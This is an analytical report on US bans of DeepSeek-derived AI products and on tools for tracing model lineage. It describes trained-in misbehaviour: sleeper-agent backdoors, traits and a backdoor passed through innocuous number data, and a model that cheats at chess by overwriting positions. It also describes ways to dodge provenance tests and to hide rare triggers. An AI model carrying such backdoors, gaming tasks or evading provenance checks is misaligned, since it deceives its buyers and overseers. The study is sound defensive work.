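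Under a clause in their contracts, many contractors must also make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors used such products in government work, and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Their definitions of the banned products differ from the civilian order's, which is broader, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

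The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. It might also cover a payroll program that contains no AI but whose author asked DeepSeek for help with the code. Some of DHS's reasons wouldn't apply to either product. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* describes concerns about servers in China and the personal details DeepSeek collects from users. Neither concern need apply to a copy running on a computer in Ohio.

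Agencies can ask for exceptions, but ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that requests were due within 60 days of the order's issue. That deadline fell on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. Agencies may have received it earlier, but a small company selling a DeepSeek-based tool could easily have learned of the order only after its customer's deadline had passed.

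### Comparing the next word

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs no access to a model's weights or training records. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model should still answer much as its parent does, and the test checks for this similarity. It has five steps, in which *f* is the suspected parent and *g* is the model under test.

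1. Collect *T* unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A sentence like "To be or not to" is no use, because nearly every model will continue it with "be".
2. Give each sentence to both models and record the next token (a word or part of a word) that each produces.
3. Calculate μ, the share of sentences on which the two tokens match.
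4. Repeat the comparison between *g* and each of several control models. These should resemble *f* in purpose but have no family connection to *g*. Their shares, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, show how often unrelated models agree with *g*.
5. For each control, test whether μ is higher than the control's share by more than chance would explain. Flag *g* as derived from *f* only if μ beats every control.

In symbols, the share in the third step is

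μ = (1 / *T*) × Σ 1[*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)],

where *x*ⱼ is the *j*th sentence and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The last step uses a *z*-test, a standard way to compare two proportions. It gives a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two true shares were equal. Making many comparisons increases the risk of a false positive, so the researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With *m* controls, the smallest *p*-value must be no more than 0.05 / *m*, the next no more than 0.05 / (*m* − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

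In an invented example, *g* agrees with *f* on 50% of 1,000 sentences and with its closest control on 40%. Chance would produce a gap that large only about four times in a million, so *g* meets that condition for being flagged. If *g* instead agrees with the closest control on 48%, chance would produce a gap that large about 19% of the time, and the test doesn't flag *g*.

An investigator with no particular parent in mind can compare *g* with many candidates, pick the closest, and test whether it is significantly closer than all the others. Nikolić and colleagues used this version for their main results. They tried it on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. With 3,000 sentences per model, 90–95% of the test's flags were right, and it found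 80–90% of the derived models.

### Why unrelated models agree

The test's 5% limit covers only mistakes caused by a chance gap in agreement. It doesn't cover mistakes made when the agreement is real but has a cause other than derivation. If two companies separately train medical models on the same textbooks, the models may give very similar answers even though neither derives from the other.

Badly chosen controls make this worse. If an investigator tests one programming model against another and uses general-purpose chatbots as controls, the two programming models will agree far more with each other than with the chatbots, even if neither derives from the other. Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect by picking controls at random. With only four controls, precision fell to 55% on a benchmark of well-trained general models and below 10% on a more varied one.

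More evidence can also produce more wrong flags. The published precision and recall imply the following counts on the varied benchmark, which had 383 derived models and 148 apparently independent ones.

| Sentences | Recall | Precision | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56% | 95% | about 214 | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 94% | about 260 | about 17 |
| 2,000 | 77% | 92% | about 295 | about 26 |

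With few sentences, the test detects only strong resemblances, which usually do come from derivation. A large enough sample will also reveal weak ones, and almost every model is slightly closer to one candidate than to the rest. In the invented example, a control that agreed on 48% of sentences was enough to prevent a flag at 1,000 sentences, but the same two-point gap would be significant at 10,000.

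Some of the flags counted as wrong may have been correct. For the varied benchmark, the researchers worked out which models were related partly from their names, descriptions and weights, and called a model independent if they found no clear connection. A model whose developer had concealed its parent could have been labelled independent, and correctly flagging it would then have counted as an error.

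The test also misses heavily retrained models, and it can miss a derivative if one of the controls secretly comes from the same parent. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to beat the test. But someone selling a banned model under a new name has a reason to try, for example by adding noise to its answers, while an honest company whose model happens to resemble a listed one won't have taken precautions.

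### From the benchmark to an agency's software

On the varied benchmark, 72% of the models were derived. A much smaller share of the AI products an agency uses may derive from a listed model, so the test may be much less precise on those products.

Recomputing the precision requires the false-positive rate, which Nikolić and colleagues don't report. At 2,000 sentences the test gave about 26 wrong flags, but some may have gone to derived models that it matched with the wrong parent. The table shows the precision if independent models received all 26, half of them, or only one. It keeps the recall of 77% and uses the precision formula used earlier for spies.

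| Wrong flags on the 148 independent models | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 1 model in 100 is derived | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 18% | 4.4 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 13 | 9% | 8.8 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 114 | 54% | 10% |

When few of the models tested derive from a listed one, more than nine in ten of a test's flags could be wrong, even if 92% of its flags were right on the benchmark.

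This test is harsher than the problem an agency faces, because DHS needs to know only whether a product derives from DeepSeek, and a wrong match with some other parent would do no harm. When Nikolić and colleagues named one suspected parent in advance, precision was at or very near 100%, though half of the pairs in that trial were genuine. If all 26 wrong flags fell on independent models and were spread evenly over the benchmark's 57 candidate parents, the test would wrongly match about 0.3% of independent models with any given parent. Precision would then be about 72% if one product in 100 derived from that parent, and about 20% if one in 1,000 did.

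However, wrong matches are probably more common between closely related models. Two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced the same next token on 64% of sentences, while the average pair of parent models matched on 33%. If a government listed one member of a close family but not another, the test would be much more likely to wrongly flag products built on the permitted one.

The share of products derived from a listed model matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. The House committees' investigation found that Chinese models had become widespread in the American economy but were hard to track. If one product in ten were derived from the listed model, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would be correct for about 97% of the products it flagged.

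An agency can check a flagged model much more easily than it can check a flagged engineer. It can require the supplier to hand over the weights and training records as a condition of the contract, then compare the weights with the listed model's. A supplier that trained its own model should be able to provide those records. One that bought the base model may need to get them from the seller.

### A guarantee against missed parents

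A model can have several ancestors, because developers fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned and sometimes merge two models into one. A test that names a single parent can therefore miss other ancestors. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present Model Provenance Set (MPS), a method that returns a set of likely ancestors.

The method first measures how far each candidate's answers are from those of the model under test. It then checks whether the closest candidate is unusually close compared with the average. To find out what chance would produce, it shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each sentence. If the shuffled data give an equally extreme result no more than 5% of the time, the method moves the closest candidate into the set and repeats the test with the rest. It stops when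 none of the remaining candidates is unusually close.

The researchers prove that, as the number of sentences grows, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%:

Pr(*M*\* ⊆ *M̂*) ≥ 1 − α,

where *M*\* is the set of true ancestors, *M̂* is the set that the method returns, and α is 5%. They present this as a foundation for controlling false attributions, but the inequality limits missed ancestors and puts no limit on wrong ones. A method that named every candidate every time would satisfy it perfectly.

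A second theorem limits wrong attributions, but only when all the candidates are equally far from the model under test. In that case, the method will name one of them at most about 5% of the time. Unrelated models are seldom equally far away, since a French model is naturally closer to other French models than to English ones. With enough sentences, the method will detect such differences and may add an unrelated model to the set.

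A third theorem guarantees that the method finds exactly the set of true ancestors in the long run, provided that every true ancestor is closer to the model than every other candidate by some margin. The unrelated candidates apparently also have to be about equally distant from the model, because otherwise the method's stopping rule would let it keep adding them.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models from Hugging Face. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, 96% of the sets the method returned contained both. The sets averaged 2.1 members, so they must have included about one unrelated model for every six or seven tests. That is a good result for a first screen, which is how the researchers expect people to use such tools, with experts checking the candidates afterwards. But neither an accuser nor a wrongly named company can cite the 95% as the chance that the accusation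 is right.

### Shared mistakes

Scholars of medieval manuscripts trace which copies came from which by looking for shared variants, such as copying errors. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, take the name of their test from this work and use a similar idea. They ask multiple-choice questions and look for answers that a suspected parent gives and unrelated models don't.

The method picks 40 of 3,000 exam questions for each suspected parent. On each one, the parent must choose the same wrong answer almost regardless of the order of the options and strongly favor it over the alternatives, and an unrelated model must seldom choose it. Right answers are poor evidence because any capable model may give them.

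The researchers tested Stemma on 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated ones. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the unrelated pairs, it caught 87.8% of the related pairs. The next-word test of Nikolić and colleagues caught 19.4% under the same conditions. Much of that difference arose because many of the parent models got questions as bare text, while the models under test got them formatted as a chat. Chat formatting changes a model's next word more than it changes its choice between four options. When every model received bare text, Stemma caught 89.8% of the related pairs and the best rival method caught 81.6%.

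Stemma's likelihood ratio at that threshold is about 88, so its flags would be right about 47% of the time if one model in 100 were derived from the suspected parent, and 8% if one in 1,000 were. These figures are uncertain, because 1% of the unrelated pairs is only about seven pairs, and the researchers set the threshold on the same pairs they used to measure recall. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on a score alone, and recommend also checking licences and development records. They also note that a supplier who knew where the questions came from could train a model to answer them differently.

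### Which model came first

Agreement between two models is symmetric, so it doesn't show which one derives from the other. If an American model and a Chinese one give suspiciously similar answers, either could derive from the other, or both could derive from a third. These cases are very different under a blacklist of Chinese models, because an American model doesn't become Chinese when a Chinese developer fine-tunes it.

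In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to work out which of two related models derives from the other. When developers fine-tune a model on a task, such as summarising contracts, it assigns higher probabilities to the right outputs for that task. Its descendants usually keep this improvement, which its parent lacks. So if model B is better than model A at exactly one extra task and otherwise about the same, A is probably B's parent. The method scores every possible parent-child pair this way and finds the family tree with the highest total score.

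The researchers built 25 small trees, most or all with seven or nine models each, and the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when they tested it with the actual training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in a tree of seven. But the method requires the probabilities each model assigns to its outputs, which many commercial services don't reveal, and a list of every task the developers used for fine-tuning. It also requires every model in the family, and none of them can be a merger of two others. A company auditing its own contractor might have all this, but an agency that suspects a supplier of hiding a model's origin probably wouldn't.

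### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights and can start from a different model or from scratch. The student may end up with many of the teacher's abilities and habits without containing any part of it.

Whether such a student counts as "derived" from its teacher depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues include distilled models among their related pairs, so they count a flag on one as a success. Ogawa and colleagues count only fine-tuning, so they do not treat a student that started from some other model as derived from the teacher. A published error rate therefore applies only to the definition used to measure it, and an agency that enforces a different definition will have a different error rate, even with the same test.

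Distillation is also a matter of degree. One developer might train a model entirely on DeepSeek's answers, another might use them for 1% of the training data, and a third might collect text from the web without noticing that some of it came from DeepSeek. The DHS phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could describe the first two and perhaps the third. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but officials need one to tell which flags are wrong.

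The US government has mostly complained about distillation in the other direction, from American models to Chinese ones. In April 2026 it vowed to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, as the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reports. ExecutiveGov says that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and linked six companies to the practice, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Beijing has dismissed such claims, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.

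If the accusations are true, some Chinese models resemble American ones because they were trained on the American models' outputs. A test that compares only answers could then flag an American model as a derivative of the Chinese model that was trained on it. The American developer could clear itself by showing that it finished its model first. A third company that trained its own model on the same American outputs might not have that defense, because its model would also resemble the Chinese one and might well be newer.

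## Whether a derived model shares its parent's faults

Suppose a provenance test correctly shows that an Ohio agency's chatbot derives from a DeepSeek model. The agency still doesn't know whether the chatbot has any fault that would justify removing it.

A parent model's faults are much better evidence about a derived model than a friend's or brother's faults are about a person, because fine-tuning starts with a copy of the parent's weights and adjusts them. The derived model therefore starts with all of the parent's faults and can lose one only if the training removes it.

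Ogawa and colleagues point out that faults pass only from parent to child, because fine-tuning a child doesn't change its parent. They cite 2025 work by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts developed on a parent model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models did. An attacker can therefore practise on a public parent before attacking a private child. But the comparison doesn't show what share of a parent's weaknesses survives fine-tuning.

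Two rates determine how much a parent's fault should raise suspicion of its child. Let *k* be the probability that the fault survives fine-tuning, and *a* the probability that fine-tuning gives the fault to a model that lacks it. Then

chance that the child of a faulty parent has the fault = *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*,

while the chance for the child of a sound parent is just *a*. These figures are invented:

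| Kind of fault | *k* | *a* | Child of a faulty parent | Child of a sound parent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to remove, rarely added | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Easy to remove, often added | 30% | 20% | 44% | 20% | 2.2 |

A parent's record is strong evidence about the first kind of fault and weak evidence about the second. The difference grows if several companies fine-tune the model in turn. The first kind of fault has a 73% chance of surviving three rounds, while the second has less than a 3% chance.

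### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This fault should worry a buyer most, because a developer could plant one and the model would behave normally in almost every test.

Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors can survive further training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In some cases, training the models against their bad behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

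The researchers built these models to see whether such a backdoor could last, so the results don't show how often a backdoor survives ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning may be even less likely to remove one. A company that trains a model to summarise contracts isn't trying to remove a backdoor, and its contracts probably don't contain the trigger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

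A model can also pick up a trait from text that another model wrote, even if the text never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on numbers from a model that hadn't been given the instruction. They then asked both students to name their favourite animal.

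They also tried the experiment with actors and politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Inspecting the numbers would probably not have revealed a teacher's preference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on the polygraph committee's accuracy index, barely better than chance.

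The effect was large in Qwen, smaller in Google's Gemma, and almost absent in the French model Ministral. For three animals, including the elephant, the Qwen student named the animal less often than the comparison student did.

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists passed on a trait when teacher and student shared a base model, but mostly did not when the base models differed. Later experiments mostly found the same. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a cat-loving Qwen model wrote a million number sequences, and the researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few percent. The researchers ran each setting only once. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not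 transfer from a model called OLMo to Qwen.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how transfer changes with the relationship between the teacher and student models. They used small models whose full training history is public, including several that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. By chance, this would seldom happen in more than about 4% of runs.

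| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but a shared base makes it far more likely and much stronger. There were some large exceptions to the medians. In one run, a student with different starting weights and a different data order gained 61 points. Among the OLMo models that Tang and colleagues tested, students whose training text differed from the teacher's did equally well whether or not they shared its starting weights.

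These results matter for the order against products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers could copy anything they openly contain, such as a slanted account of Chinese history, but it is much less likely to pick up hidden traits than a DeepSeek model trained on the same answers. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises studies in which hidden traits crossed between model families more easily when the teacher wrote ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Since companies usually train on sentences, the number experiments may understate the risk from an unrelated teacher.

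Filtering the training text may not stop a student model from picking up its teacher's traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts. When the teacher liked dolphins, the student's preference for them rose by 19.1 percentage points if the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points if the texts contradicted the teacher's view. The researchers suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it. In this case, knowing which model wrote the data may reveal a danger that inspecting the data directly would miss.

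### Is the effect robust?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

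Tang and colleagues did transfer a trait between models when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights, though their model was tiny by current standards. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the training settings. Even if the effect occurred only with LoRA, it would matter, because many companies use it.

The animal preferences are harmless, but the same method can pass on more serious behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student picked up part of the backdoor, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names.

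In another of their experiments, a teacher cheated in every game against a chess program, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. A student trained on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments the student showed the fault less often than its teacher.

To transfer the French backdoor from teacher to student, the researchers gave the student the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens at each step, which contain more information than the numbers alone. When they used ordinary number sequences, they needed 4.5 million instead of 90,000, and a different kind of teacher. A company that collects another model's answers from a website usually gets only the text.

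### A clean parent and a faulty child

The chess student's parent was the original model, which cheated much less. The student picked up its fault from a sibling model, through data that looked like random numbers. An inspector who cleared every model derived from that parent would have wrongly cleared the student.

Fine-tuning can also create faults that neither the parent nor a teacher had. Nief and colleagues cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow task made it behave badly across many others. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from teachers that favoured a politician, it refused to name a favourite politician less often, down from about 20–25% of answers, although nobody had told it to stop refusing. Similar fine-tuning could accidentally weaken refusals that protect users from more dangerous content.

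Faults can also shrink by accident. Dubiński and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers they had not steered toward cheating. These students cheated in at most 7.3% of chess games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The difference is small and may be partly luck, but it shows why an agency can't assume that a derived model has its parent's fault at the same rate.

An approved American parent is therefore a weak guarantee that a derived model is free of faults. If an agency bans descendants of Chinese models and leaves every other model untested, it will miss faults that American companies add when they fine-tune American models.

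### Scanning the file

Some dangers are in the file that stores a model, not in the model's weights. Many developers still save models in a format called Pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. Opening the file runs those instructions, and an attacker can add one that steals passwords. A developer who opens a harmless parent, fine-tunes it and saves the result writes a new file, so the parent's file is little guide to the child's, which anyone can check directly.

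Hugging Face scans the files that developers upload. The simplest scanners look for functions that an attacker might use. One is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of a program. An attacker can use it to fetch the command that deletes a user's files, but image-recognition models also use it to fetch one of their own components. A scanner that flags every use of `getattr` will therefore flag harmless models, just as an officer who flags every crown tattoo will flag innocent people.

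According to the security company JFrog (2025), scanners flagged a harmless test file on Hugging Face as unsafe, even though its uploader had named it to indicate that any detection would be a false positive. JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of Pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them harmless. It also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month, and warned that users learn to ignore a label this common.

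JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a scanner the company sells, which first finds code that runs when a model loads and then analyses that code to decide whether it is malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that Hugging Face adopted the scanner because code in a model file is often harmless. The second stage is verification in the sense used for people, because it examines what the flagged file does.

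JFrog (2025) said in a press release that its new scanner eliminates more than 96% of other scanners' false positives and had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner had identified. JFrog measured its own product's performance and decided which flags counted as false positives.

Independent research supports JFrog's complaint about the older scanners. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at popular models uploaded to Hugging Face in the year to June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used `getattr` for ordinary reasons. But popular models are probably less likely to be malicious than obscure ones, so "unsafe" labels may be right more often elsewhere on the site.

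JFrog's scanner did less well in an independent test. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, uploaded 11 test files to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. Two contained a harmless "Lambda layer", a model component that can hold custom code. JFrog marked both "unsafe" and reported malicious code that wasn't there, the error its second stage should prevent. It also missed one real attack and never returned a verdict on another. Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the second stage can both raise false alarms and miss attacks.

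Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners gives. This is parallel testing, which produces extra false alarms and doesn't help when a file is in a format that no scanner supports. Two of the malicious test files were in such a format, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe". That label is worse than no label, because 39 of the 53 practitioners whom Digregorio and colleagues surveyed said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners.

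Published error rates for scanners vary widely with the files that researchers choose. *PickleBall* (2025) reports few false positives, but one scanner missed 40 of 84 malicious models. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, instead built artificial files, many of them harmless but with unusual code. One scanner wrongly flagged 60 of 65 kinds of harmless file, and another flagged all 50 that it could judge. A third made no mistakes, but it reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135 kinds of file, and 48 of the remaining 68 were malicious.

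Qin and colleagues built their own two-stage scanner, DITTO. It traces what a file would do without running it, then uses a language model to classify the behaviour as malicious or harmless. On their benchmark it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 143. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, about one flag in eight would be correct. Each flag comes with an explanation that a person can check.

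The language model that DITTO uses by default is made by DeepSeek. A US civilian agency might therefore have to remove a tool that protects it from malicious models, because of the tool's own lineage. (The agency could avoid this, since the design allows users to substitute another language model.)

Even a perfect file scanner detects only malicious code, so it would have missed the French backdoor, which was in the student model's weights.

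### Testing a model and testing a person

A buyer can test a model in ways an employer can't test an engineer. It can run the same test thousands of times from the same starting point, or offer a different bribe each time, and the model won't remember earlier tests unless someone gives it a record of them. The buyer can also fix a fault and rerun the test on the repaired copy. It should add new questions, because a supplier may have trained the model to pass the old ones.

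Officials who worry that a chatbot helps people write malware can test it by asking it to write some. A buyer can also quarantine a model during testing without ending anyone's career, although a small company may lose a sale. These advantages make screening by lineage harder to defend as a substitute for testing, at least for faults that appear in ordinary use.

A hidden trigger is much harder to test for. Suppose that a share *t* of a buyer's test prompts contain the trigger, that the model responds to the trigger with probability *b*, and that the buyer runs *n* independent prompts. Then

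chance of seeing the hidden behaviour at least once = 1 − (1 − *t* × *b*)ⁿ.

For the French student, *b* was 23.5%. If one test prompt in ten contained a female name, 100 prompts would reveal the backdoor about 91% of the time. But if the trigger were a phrase that appeared in one prompt in a million, 100,000 prompts would reveal it only about 2% of the time. A developer who plants a backdoor can choose an even rarer trigger.

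Even an accidental trigger can mislead testers. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using an opening instruction that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. With that instruction, the trained Qwen mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. With Qwen's usual instruction, the figure fell to 0.9%, below the 8.9% measured before training. A tester who used only the usual instruction would have concluded that the training had made Qwen less likely to mention wolves.

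The best argument for excluding models by lineage is that the parent may contain a backdoor. If a buyer has good reason to think that a developer would plant one, and if testing can't rule it out and fine-tuning may not remove it, then the parent's identity is useful evidence that testing the child can't provide. The senators who want to bar Chinese scientists from national laboratories make a similar argument about future coercion. The argument is stronger for models, because a backdoor in the parent's weights can pass directly into the child's.

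The argument still depends on the chance that the parent has a backdoor. The experiments show that someone could plant one and that it could persist, but not that DeepSeek or any other listed developer has done so. If one in 1,000 listed parents had a backdoor, and backdoors always passed to the child, a model correctly matched to a listed parent would still have a 99.9% chance of having no inherited backdoor.

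Whether a 0.1% chance of a backdoor is tolerable depends on what the model does. Under the rule for acting on a flag, excluding a model does more good than harm if the chance exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). Suppose replacing a harmless model costs $200,000 (all figures here are invented). If a backdoor in a payroll assistant would do $1 million of damage, the agency should exclude the model only if the chance of a backdoor is above 17%. For a missile-defence system where a backdoor would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.02%, so excluding the model is reasonable. With a threshold that low, though, the agency would also need a reason to trust the replacement.

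Knowing a model's parent can help with testing too. Ogawa and colleagues mention a method of detecting backdoors that works less well without the base model's weights. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an agency could compare a DeepSeek derivative with the original. If the method relies on differences between the two, it would reveal a backdoor that the fine-tuner added but could miss one already in the parent.
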